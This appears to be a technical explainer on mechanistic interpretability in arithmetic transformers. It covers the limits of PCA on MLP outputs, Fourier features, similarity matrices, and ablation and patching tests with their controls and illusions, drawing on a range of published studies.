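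### A code with no leading component

The extreme case is a one-hot code, which gives each of N answers its own coordinate, set to 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. If the answers are equally common, the covariance matrix has 1/N − 1/N² on its diagonal and −1/N² everywhere else. Any vector whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1/N. There are N − 1 independent vectors of this kind, so PCA finds N − 1 components with equal variance:

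| Number of answers | Each component | First two | First four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% (only three exist) |
| 10 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| 29 | 3.6% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| 97 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With four answers, the points form a regular tetrahedron, so every pair is the same distance apart. Since the variances are equal, PCA can return any axes. One choice shows the four points as a square, which suggests that each answer has two near neighbours and one distant one. Another shows a triangle with the fourth point in the middle, as if one answer were an average of the rest. Both plots are correct projections, but they are misleading because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart.

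A linear classifier can read parity perfectly from a one-hot code over ten digits, but parity probably won't appear among the principal components. It accounts for one ninth of the variance, the same as any other direction in the code, so PCA is no more likely to return it as a component than any other direction.

### A model whose MLP needs nine directions

MLP outputs can be less spread out than this. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97. When they cut the matrix that produces the MLP output down to its strongest directions, they needed about 9 of the 128 to preserve 99% of the test accuracy. This fits the mechanism, because the embeddings used about four Fourier pairs, or eight directions.

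In runs that generalised, about 12 directions held 99% of the same matrix's total squared strength, compared with 61 to 79 in runs that only memorised their training pairs. These counts describe the weights, and the variance of the outputs also depends on how strongly the inputs drive each direction. But cutting the matrix to nine directions confines the MLP output to nine dimensions, so correct answers require at most nine.

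Mehendale and Chopra also trained a network with no attention, which read both numbers as one-hot vectors. It spread its first-layer weights over about 45 of the 48 available frequencies. When the network was trained to reproduce one-hot targets exactly, keeping the outputs within 10% required 122 to 127 of the 128 first-layer directions. A one-hot target has equal strength at every frequency (the flat spectrum in the table above), so the network could not leave any out.

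*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites similar extremes in earlier work, including trained transformers that used three to eight frequencies and a network Andrey Gromov built by hand, in which each neuron handles one frequency and the neurons together cover them all. The spread in an MLP output therefore depends heavily on how many frequencies the solution uses. The model in *Learning to grok* has to handle hundreds of rules instead of one, which may be why its MLP outputs fill more dimensions.

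### Comparing every pair of inputs

In *Learning to grok*, a similarity matrix was more informative than the principal components. The team took the layer outputs for all 841 final pairs (x, y), as they had for PCA, and calculated the cosine similarity between every two outputs, giving an 841 × 841 matrix.

At the output of the two-layer model's first layer, the matrix has a kaleidoscopic pattern. Similarity is high between pairs with the same ratio y/x modulo 29, which is the feature that ratio matching requires. For instance, (4, 21) and (8, 13) both have the ratio 27.

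Apart from (0, 0), the pairs fall into 30 classes of 28, one for each ratio and one for x = 0. If the vectors depended only on the class and all classes were equally dissimilar, they would form a one-hot code with 29 principal components of equal variance. The top four would account for 14% of the total, not far from the figures for the MLPs. Other arrangements could produce similar percentages, so this doesn't confirm that the MLP output is such a code. But it shows that a clear pattern in the similarities can be invisible in a PCA plot.

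This matrix is a normalised version of the Gram matrix described earlier, so PCA starts from nearly the same information. A plot keeps two or three components, whereas the matrix includes them all. But the matrix doesn't supply directions to ablate, and a pattern may be invisible until someone sorts the inputs in the right order. Only about 3% of the comparisons in this example are between pairs in the same class.

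The matrices also showed that the four-layer model changed its method when the prompt contained more examples. With two examples, the last layer gave nearly identical vectors for all pairs except those whose ratio matched that of one of the examples. With more examples, pairs with the same value of ax + by had similar vectors, as expected if the model combines examples to work out the answer.

These similarities describe the whole output of a layer, including what the skip connection carries past the MLP. The team attributes the division to the MLP partly because its hidden neurons show regular patterns when plotted against x and y. The team found no comparably clear sign of addition in the MLPs. Computing the same matrix on the residual stream just before and just after an MLP would show more directly what that MLP contributes.

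### Reading the neurons

Tao and colleagues studied individual neurons in their one-layer model of pseudo-random numbers. They fixed the generator's rule, varied the starting number, and plotted each hidden neuron's activation at position 129 of the sequence against the correct next number. Each neuron fired in sharp, regularly spaced spikes with its own period, and only a few neurons were active for any given answer.

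Tao and colleagues measured how much a single neuron adds to the score of each possible answer by silencing all the other neurons and multiplying the MLP output by the unembedding matrix. They left out the skip connection because it would have distorted the result. One neuron raised the scores of evenly spaced numbers, including the right answer. As they restored more neurons, the scores added up at the right answer, and the other peaks became weaker relative to it.

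For example, if there are 15 possible answers and the right one is 7, a neuron with period 3 raises the scores of 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13. A neuron with period 5 raises those of 2, 7 and 12. Neither neuron identifies the answer alone, but 7 is the only answer whose score both raise.

PCA can need many components even when neurons respond periodically. A smooth wave takes two dimensions whatever its period. But if each of 64 neurons fires for a different remainder modulo 64, the neurons form a one-hot code, and their spiked responses spread the variance equally over 63 components.

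Reading a neuron through the unembedding is most reliable in the last layer, where only the final normalisation comes between the MLP and the unembedding. An earlier MLP may write information that only a later layer uses.

When researchers can list every input, they can also apply a Fourier transform over the inputs. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) did this for an MLP that adds three numbers, x, y and z. It measured activity before the neurons' nonlinearity, after it, at the MLP output and at the final decoder. Waves with the same frequency in x, y and z, which depend only on x + y + z, became dominant over the course of these four points. The method therefore located the addition without choosing components by variance.

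*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* chose its directions from the weights. The product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding shows which combinations of neurons affect the scores. For one frequency w, the activations along such a direction were approximately

147.4 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 145.8 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The two coefficients are almost equal, so this is close to 146.6 cos(w(a + b)), the wave for the sum. This formula doesn't explain how ReLU neurons produce the wave. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that earlier work left that step unexplained, and tries to explain it.

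### Measurements in language models

The gap between attention and MLP outputs also appears in large models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured it using effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors occupies. For singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, let pₖ be the share of sₖ in their sum. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

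The effective rank equals N when N singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The four vectors in the first worked example have singular values in the ratio 2 to 1, so their effective rank is 1.89.

Wang and colleagues collected 10 million vectors of each type from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose stream has 4,096 dimensions:

| | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|
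| Effective rank, as a share of the full dimension | about 60% | about 90% |
| Share of dimensions needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% |

To measure what the model uses (second row), Wang and colleagues set the output to zero, restored its strongest directions step by step, and recorded how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. They found the same contrast in other model families. They traced the low rank of attention outputs partly to the output matrix, which shrinks some directions, and suggested that different heads write to overlapping subspaces.

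These results support the direction of the contrast in *Learning to grok* but not its size. Even 39.1% of 4,096 dimensions is about 1,600, so attention outputs on ordinary text can't be reduced to a few components either. On narrower data, a few components can capture most of the variance. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), the top three components held between 70% and 91% of the variance in the outputs of selected heads on two data sets.

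### Different frequencies in attention and MLP outputs

Attention and MLP outputs can also carry different features. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260. They passed each block's output through the unembedding and applied a Fourier transform to the scores of the possible answers. Strong low frequencies, which encode the answer's approximate size, appeared only in the MLP outputs. Both outputs had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which help determine the answer's parity and last digit.

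Zhou and colleagues then removed one band of frequencies at a time, with the dividing line at a period of about 10.4. The model's accuracy was 99.7% before any removal:

| Frequencies removed from | Low removed | High removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP outputs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors are consistent with the MLP and attention layers handling different parts of the calculation. Without low frequencies in the MLP outputs, answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without high frequencies in the attention outputs, the errors were smaller than 6.

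MLPs may handle parity as well as attention. Removing the high frequencies from the MLP outputs alone lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but removing them when they are already missing from the attention outputs lowers it by a further 51. In one MLP, in layer 33, parity was the strongest frequency. A researcher looking for parity in a pre-trained model should therefore examine both the attention and MLP blocks.

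This finding doesn't explain why MLP outputs spread over many components, because PCA would easily find a slow wave over the numbers. The division between attention and MLPs may also be absent from models trained only on arithmetic. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from scratch, neither block showed the periodic peaks, and accuracy was 94.4%. *Convergent Evolution* later found that tokenisation affects whether circular representations develop. When a sum spans several tokens, each output token requires addition modulo 1,000, and the representations develop. With one token per number, whether they developed depended on the optimiser.

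### When PCA of an MLP output works

PCA can show the structure of an MLP output clearly when the answers fall into few classes and all the vectors come from one position. The final MLP in Kruthoff's addition models, which groups sums by answer digit, meets both conditions. The total variance is the spread of the class averages plus the scatter within each class, and PCA finds the classes if the spread of the averages is concentrated in a few directions.

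Suppose that the class averages account for 20% of the variance and that the scatter fills 100 other directions evenly, with 0.8% in each. Whether the classes show up depends on how the model arranges them:

| Arrangement of the class averages | Variance per component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten digits in three dimensions | 6.7% | PC1 to PC3 show the classes |
| One-hot code for ten digits | 2.2% | The classes lead, but over nine components |
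| One-hot code for 97 answers | 0.2% | The scatter hides the classes |

Three components that account for only 20% of the variance can fully describe the answer if the other 80% is unrelated to it.

Averaging the vectors in each class before PCA reduces the scatter. With 100 independent vectors per class, the variance of the scatter falls by a factor of 100, and even the 97 answers stand out. But averaging can't make a one-hot code easier to plot, because the class averages are still all equally far apart.

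A periodic signal in a network's embeddings can be strong even when a linear classifier cannot use it. *Convergent Evolution* compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, after training both on the same text. The last digits of numbers produced a stronger periodic signal in the LSTM's embeddings, meaning the averages of the ten digit classes were farther apart in total. But a linear classifier could identify the last digit only from the transformer's embeddings, because the LSTM's embeddings were too scattered within each class.

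## Testing whether the model uses a component

To find out whether a model uses a component, a researcher has to change the component while the model runs and see whether the answers change. A clear PCA plot doesn't show this. In Darade and Thorat's base-conversion models, for example, the output positions did not read the quotient from the token where a linear readout could recover it.

### Keep, remove and patch

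Let μ be the mean vector, let v₁, v₂ and so on be the components, each of length 1, and let sᵢ = (h − μ)·vᵢ be the score of a vector h on component i. Each of the standard tests replaces h with a changed vector h′ and lets the rest of the model run as usual:

| Test | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top k components | h′ = μ + s₁v₁ + … + sₖvₖ | Do these components carry enough information? |
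| Remove component i | h′ = h − sᵢvᵢ | Does the model need this component? |
| Patch component i | h′ = h + (sᵢ* − sᵢ)vᵢ | Does the answer change as the label predicts? |

In the last row, sᵢ* is the score of another input on the same component.

Keeping only the top k components is a good first test because it needs no labels. The researcher raises k from 0 and records the accuracy at each value. High accuracy at k = 3 means that the top three components are enough for the inputs tested, though one of them may be unnecessary. If h is a block's output, the skip connection still carries the rest of the residual stream past the change, so accuracy may be high even if the components matter little. The accuracy at k = 0, where the mean vector replaces h for every input, shows how well the model does without them.

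Removing a component sets its score to the average, which is 0. A fall in accuracy suggests that the model needed the component, but any large change to a vector can cause errors. Accuracy may also stay the same even if the model normally uses the component, because other components may carry the same information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) also points out that normally inactive parts of a language model sometimes take over after an ablation.

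Patching can give the most specific evidence, because a good label predicts which wrong answer should appear.

### What flipping parity should do

Bai and colleagues did not run these tests on their multiplication model, but its pentagonal prism makes the predictions easy to state, assuming that each hidden state lies at the corner for the digit it is about to produce, that the unembedding vectors form the same prism, and that all ten digits are equally common. With no components, the model can only guess, and is right 10% of the time. With PC1 alone, the five digits of the right parity tie, so accuracy is 20%. Adding PC2 raises it to 40%, because a single axis through a pentagon identifies only the two most extreme corners. Adding PC3 completes the pentagon and raises accuracy to 100%.

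For a state that is about to produce a 7, the prism predicts:

| Change to the state | Predicted digit |
|---|---|
| Set PC1 to its average | 7 or 2, equally often |
| Take PC1 from a state for 4 | 2 |
| Take PC1 from a state for 3 | 7 |
| Take PC2 and PC3 from a state for 4 | 9 |
| Set PC2 and PC3 to their averages | any odd digit, equally often |
| Take everything except PC1 to PC3 from a state for 4 | 7 |

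Patching is a cleaner test than averaging here. Averaging puts the state between the two pentagons, where no real states lie, while patching moves it to the corner for 2. The average also depends on how common even digits are. If three quarters of the answers are even, as for the last digit of a product of random whole numbers, the average lies nearer the even pentagon. Setting PC1 to its average would then turn every 7 into a 2 but leave every 2 unchanged.

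Several results would count against the label or against the prism:

- If the answer stays at 7 after the flip, either the model doesn't read parity from this direction at this point, or other directions outweigh it.
- A change to another odd digit, such as 9, would refute the label, because the direction would affect the digit without affecting its parity.
- A change to 6 or 8 would reverse the parity but also change the remainder modulo 5. The direction would then carry more than parity, and the prism would be the wrong description.
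- If 2 appears only when the state moves several times the distance between the pentagons, the direction can influence the answer, but probably doesn't at the sizes that occur in normal use.

A researcher can also move the score gradually from the odd pentagon to the even one. The answer should switch from 7 to 2 near the midpoint, without passing through other digits.

The final hidden state is the easiest place to test these predictions, but not the most informative. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it, so the effect of moving along PC1 follows almost directly from multiplying PC1 by the unembedding matrix. A successful parity flip there would show that the output weights use the prism. To learn whether parity is an intermediate step in the model's multiplication, a researcher would have to flip it earlier, for example in the second layer's attention output, and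 run the last MLP on the changed vector.

### Controls

The usual control is to repeat the intervention on a random direction, but this test is often too easy to pass. In a 128-dimensional stream, a random direction accounts for 1/128 of the variance on average, or 0.8%. If parity accounts for 41%, as in one version of the ten-digit code, removing it moves a typical vector about seven times as far as removing a random direction, so a larger effect might come only from the larger change.

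A fairer control uses a random direction with the same variance as the component. For a middle component, the researcher can construct one by mixing components with more variance and components with less. No other direction varies as much as PC1, so its control instead moves the vector the same distance along a random direction. This may move the vector away from those that normal inputs produce, which makes errors in this control hard to interpret. The kind of error is more informative than the number of errors. If the changed answers were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, only one in nine would match the digit that the label predicts.

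Low-variance components need the same tests as the leading ones. The running-maximum model of Hindupur and colleagues, for example, identifies numbers mainly from directions outside PC1. A researcher can remove each component in turn and plot the drop in accuracy against explained variance. If removing a low-variance component causes a large drop, the leading components don't fully explain the model's behavior.

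The interventions should also use inputs that were not used to compute the components, because the components may fit accidents of the original sample. Reporting accuracy by type of input also helps. In Kruthoff's data, sums in which a carry passes through a 9 make up 4% of the total, so a simplified model could get all of them wrong and still score 96%.

The result should also hold for models trained from other seeds. Parity may be PC1 in one run and PC3 in another, so it is better to match components by label than by number, and then compare their effects. Kruthoff's ablations showed that models with similar plots can use the same block differently. Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee a similar mechanism either. Konda trained 50 copies of the model that predicts the rank of elliptic curves, and every pair agreed on more than 98.8% of the test curves. But accuracy fell to 82% or less somewhere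 on the straight line between any two copies' weights. The copies may use the same algorithm with their neurons in a different order, but even then a direction found in one copy can't simply be reused in another.

### Six dimensions for in-context addition

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran many of these tests on Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Each prompt contained five examples of adding the same number k, followed by a new number. The model had to infer k and add it to the new number. It was right 87% of the time for k from 1 to 30 and numbers from 1 to 100.

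To find the heads that carry k, Hu and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts with the same k. They added a weighted sum of these averages to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples. If the sum carries k, the model should add k even though the prompt doesn't mention it. They adjusted the weights to get the right answers with as few heads as possible, which left 33. Adding the outputs of these 33 heads gave 85% accuracy, compared with 31% for 33 heads chosen by an earlier method.

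Most of the 33 heads do not carry k. Hu and colleagues replaced the outputs of 30 of them with averages over all values of k, and accuracy was still 79%. They then replaced only the remaining three heads' outputs with their averages, in ordinary prompts with five examples, and accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. As a control, they did the same to 20 random sets of three heads drawn from the 30. Accuracy stayed at 86% or above for 95% of these sets. The control is demanding because these heads had also passed the initial search. The model still reached 43% accuracy without the three heads' normal outputs, so other parts of it can do some of the task.

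For each of the three heads, Hu and colleagues ran PCA on 30 average vectors, one for each k. The vectors have 128 dimensions, but six components together explain 97% of the variance. Projecting the averages onto those six dimensions only reduced accuracy from 79% to 76%. The first five components showed partly periodic patterns in k, but none was a pure wave, so they looked for combinations of the six that were pure waves and found ones with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50.

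They assigned the first four waves to the unit digit of k and the other two to its approximate size. The last two labels are less certain because k takes only 30 values. A wave with a period of 50 completes just over half a cycle in that range, so it could equally be part of a bent number line.

In the most important head, keeping only the four unit-digit dimensions caused few unit-digit errors, although the whole answer was often wrong. Removing them caused many unit-digit errors, which accounted for nearly all the wrong answers. Both results are good evidence for the unit-digit label, because it predicts which part of the answer should stay correct in each test. The evidence was slightly weaker for the third head.

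By contrast, removing the period-2 direction from the most important head did little harm to the answer or its parity. The direction is probably redundant, because the two waves of period 10 place the ten unit digits at ten different points of a circle, so the model can identify the digit without a separate parity direction. The prism has no such backup, because its circle puts n and n + 5 at the same point. The parity label can therefore be correct in both models even though only one of them needs the component. Hu and colleagues suggest that parity may be easy to get, since a random guess is right half the time, but guessing can't explain a low error rate because it would also be wrong half the time.

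In a related argument, *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) predicts that when a task varies along a few underlying coordinates, the recoverable information about it should concentrate in a small subspace. The paper also states that finding this subspace doesn't amount to recovering the full circuit. Finding the six dimensions in Llama doesn't either.

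### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A simplified model can pass the top-k test and still differ from the original on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Dan Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets and kept only the strongest directions of the keys and queries. The simplified models behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of strings but matched them less well on strings with unseen structures or deeper nesting. The team found similar gaps in models that complete computer code.

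The third component in the bracket models encodes the parity of the nesting depth. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is even exactly when the model has read an even number of brackets. The component may therefore be following the parity of position in the string instead of depth.

The result is less worrying for a task such as addition modulo 113, because researchers can run the simplified model on every possible input. It matters more for long multiplication or for sums with more digits than the training data contained, where agreement on ordinary problems is weak evidence that the models will agree on a long chain of carries. The test should include the difficult inputs that the original model handles, and researchers should compare the two models' answers one by one, since two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

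*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) offers a possible explanation. Unfamiliar inputs may require complex features that have little variance, and keeping only the top components removes those features first.

### Important features with little variance

In the main experiment of *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer network without attention to report two independent features of 32-bit strings. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was the parity of the sum of four other bits. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

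Using PCA, Lampinen and colleagues found two clusters that matched the easy feature. When they kept only the top two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature appeared in even later components.

The parity of four separate bits is harder to compute than the parity of a single digit token, because it depends on all four bits at once, whereas a model can store the parity of each of the ten digits in its embedding table. In an addition model, a carry that passes through several columns is more like the four-bit parity, so the leading components may not include it even if they include a digit's parity.

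Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. Another part comes from the number of ways to compute a complex feature. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1 by checking that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for the patterns 10 and 01. A network that mixes such methods spreads the feature over several directions, each with less variance. Rare features also had less variance than common ones. In transformers, features that the model had to output later had less variance than those it had to output earlier.

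The bias isn't universal. The fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

Interventions can reveal the low-variance feature if the researcher knows what to look for. Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference between vectors with and without each feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. These changes could reverse every answer about one feature without changing any answer about the other. The exception was that extremely large changes along the hard direction also affected the easy feature. The hard feature needed smaller changes because its variance is about a tenth of the easy feature's, so its two groups lie about a third as far apart.

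The 2025 paper argues that such interventions are not enough, because researchers usually choose their targets with PCA or a similar method. They may therefore verify the components they found and never test the ones they missed. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms and make one component look like the only cause. Ranking directions without regard to variance wouldn't help much, because most of them don't affect the output. In the example network, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the output, since there are only two outputs.

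Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a complete description of the model's behaviour and asking which parts the known components fail to explain. In the example, no intervention on the top two components would change the answers about the hard feature, so those two components can't fully explain the behaviour. This approach is more practical for arithmetic than for language because the list of possible errors is short. An addition model's answers can be wrong in one digit or several, with or without a carry, and each kind of error should depend on some component.

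Their worst case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. A computer can add two encrypted numbers correctly even though none of its intermediate values resembles either number. Such calculations are slow, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to use simpler codes. But a feature the network uses may still not be visible in a plot.

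### Patches that open a dormant pathway

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model normally uses a direction because patching it changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen with two directions. One differs between the two inputs but has no effect on later parts of the model. The other can change the output but has the same value on both inputs. A direction halfway between them both differs between the inputs and can change the output, so patching it can change the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it.

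Suppose that the coordinates of a vector along these two directions are (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B. The model reads only the second coordinate, so neither input activates it. Let v be the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The scores along v are 0.71 and −0.71. Patching the score from A into B gives

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it has on neither input, and the model's answer may change. Patching the whole vector would instead turn (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

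Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model. The model had to complete a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, so that the other is the right answer. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in an MLP's hidden activations. Patching that direction seemed to change the model's information about the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes DAS as a supervised method. The researcher proposes an algorithm for the task, and DAS learns the directions whose patching best reproduces the effect of changing one of the algorithm's variables.

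The hidden activations of an MLP are especially vulnerable because there are usually more of them than the residual stream has dimensions, so the matrix that maps them back to the stream must map many directions to zero. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is safer, and they used DAS to find a direction there that carried the order of the names. They confirmed this by checking how other parts of the model produced and used that direction.

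Similar caution applies to the last residual stream of a small arithmetic model. If the stream has 128 dimensions and the vocabulary has 12 tokens, the unembedding can read at most 12 dimensions, which leaves at least 116 unread.

PCA gives some protection against this problem. If a direction u has no variance over the data, Su = 0, where S is the covariance matrix. For a component v with variance λ,

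λ(u·v) = u·Sv = Su·v = 0

so every component with nonzero variance is at right angles to u. In the example above, PCA would return the first coordinate axis, and patching it would have no effect. DAS can find the diagonal because it searches for an effect on the output. The protection is incomplete, since a direction that is constant across one pair of inputs may vary across others, and PCA may then mix it into a component.

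A researcher can check a suspicious patch by splitting its direction into the part that affects the output of the next weights and the part that those weights map to zero. If the model uses the direction, patching along the first part alone should still change the answer. In the example, this patch has no effect because A and B have the same value along the first part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend subspace patching. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition may reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The dispute is mostly about which patches should count as illusions. The arithmetic in the example holds either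 way, and both sides' arguments support testing a direction on more than the effect the search optimised.

### Other ways to choose directions

Supervised probes choose a direction by how well it predicts a label. They can find a feature with 1% of the variance as easily as one with 50%, but they may also find information that the model doesn't use. In the same model of elliptic curves, Konda trained a probe on 20 of the 512 neurons in the last MLP. Given one random curve of each rank, the probe puts them in the right order 99.2% of the time. With 20 neurons, the model's own output weights do so 95.6% of the time, so the probe's accuracy overstates what the model gets from these neurons. DAS avoids this by optimising for effects on the output, but it has the problem with dormant pathways described above.

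Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions without labels and approximate each vector as a sum of a few of them. The dictionary can contain more directions than the stream has dimensions, and the directions need not be at right angles, so sparse autoencoders can separate overlapping features that PCA would mix. They can also give a rare feature its own direction. But training penalises squared reconstruction error, and Lampinen and colleagues warn that this favours high-variance features, as PCA does. A sparse autoencoder may therefore also miss the hard feature in their example.

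A researcher can also decompose the weights, regardless of how often inputs use them. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied singular value decomposition to the matrices of GPT-2 Small's attention heads and MLPs. They then learned how much of each direction to keep, to preserve the model's predictions with as few directions as possible. On the task with two names, they kept about 9% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a task that requires a number larger than a given one, they kept about 5%, but exact agreement with the full model was only 33%.

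The directions Ahmad and colleagues learned to keep preserved the predictions better than the same number of the largest ones, so size is a poor guide to importance in weights too. In one head, the 7th direction separated people's names from actions and the 28th responded to names, while the largest mainly marked the first token. PCA could miss the smaller directions if ordinary text rarely activates them. But a matrix may also contain directions that no input activates. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully establish what each direction causes.

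*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for studying why a head attends to one token rather than another. The method compares query-key pairs that match in a chosen feature with pairs that differ only in that feature. Averaging the products qkᵀ in each set and subtracting one average from the other gives a matrix whose singular vectors are the feature's directions in the queries and in the keys.

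Suppose a query is za, where z is the parity (±1) of one digit and a is a vector. Let the key be z′b + wc, where z′ is the parity of another digit and w is an unrelated property with an average of zero. Because w averages out, the average outer product of the query and key is abᵀ when the parities match and −abᵀ when they differ. The difference is 2abᵀ however large c is, so this method ignores w, whereas PCA on the keys would put w first if wc had more variance than z′b.

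Lee and colleagues tested the method on single heads that they trained to retrieve one of 16 items by two hidden features. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each feature when the features fit within the head's width. They then swapped two items' coordinates in both features' subspaces, and the attention moved entirely from one item to the other. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. When the features needed more dimensions than the head had, they overlapped, and the method miscounted their dimensions. Unlike PCA, the method requires the researcher to name the feature in advance. It could test whether a head matches digits by parity, but it would not have led a researcher to look for squares modulo 29.
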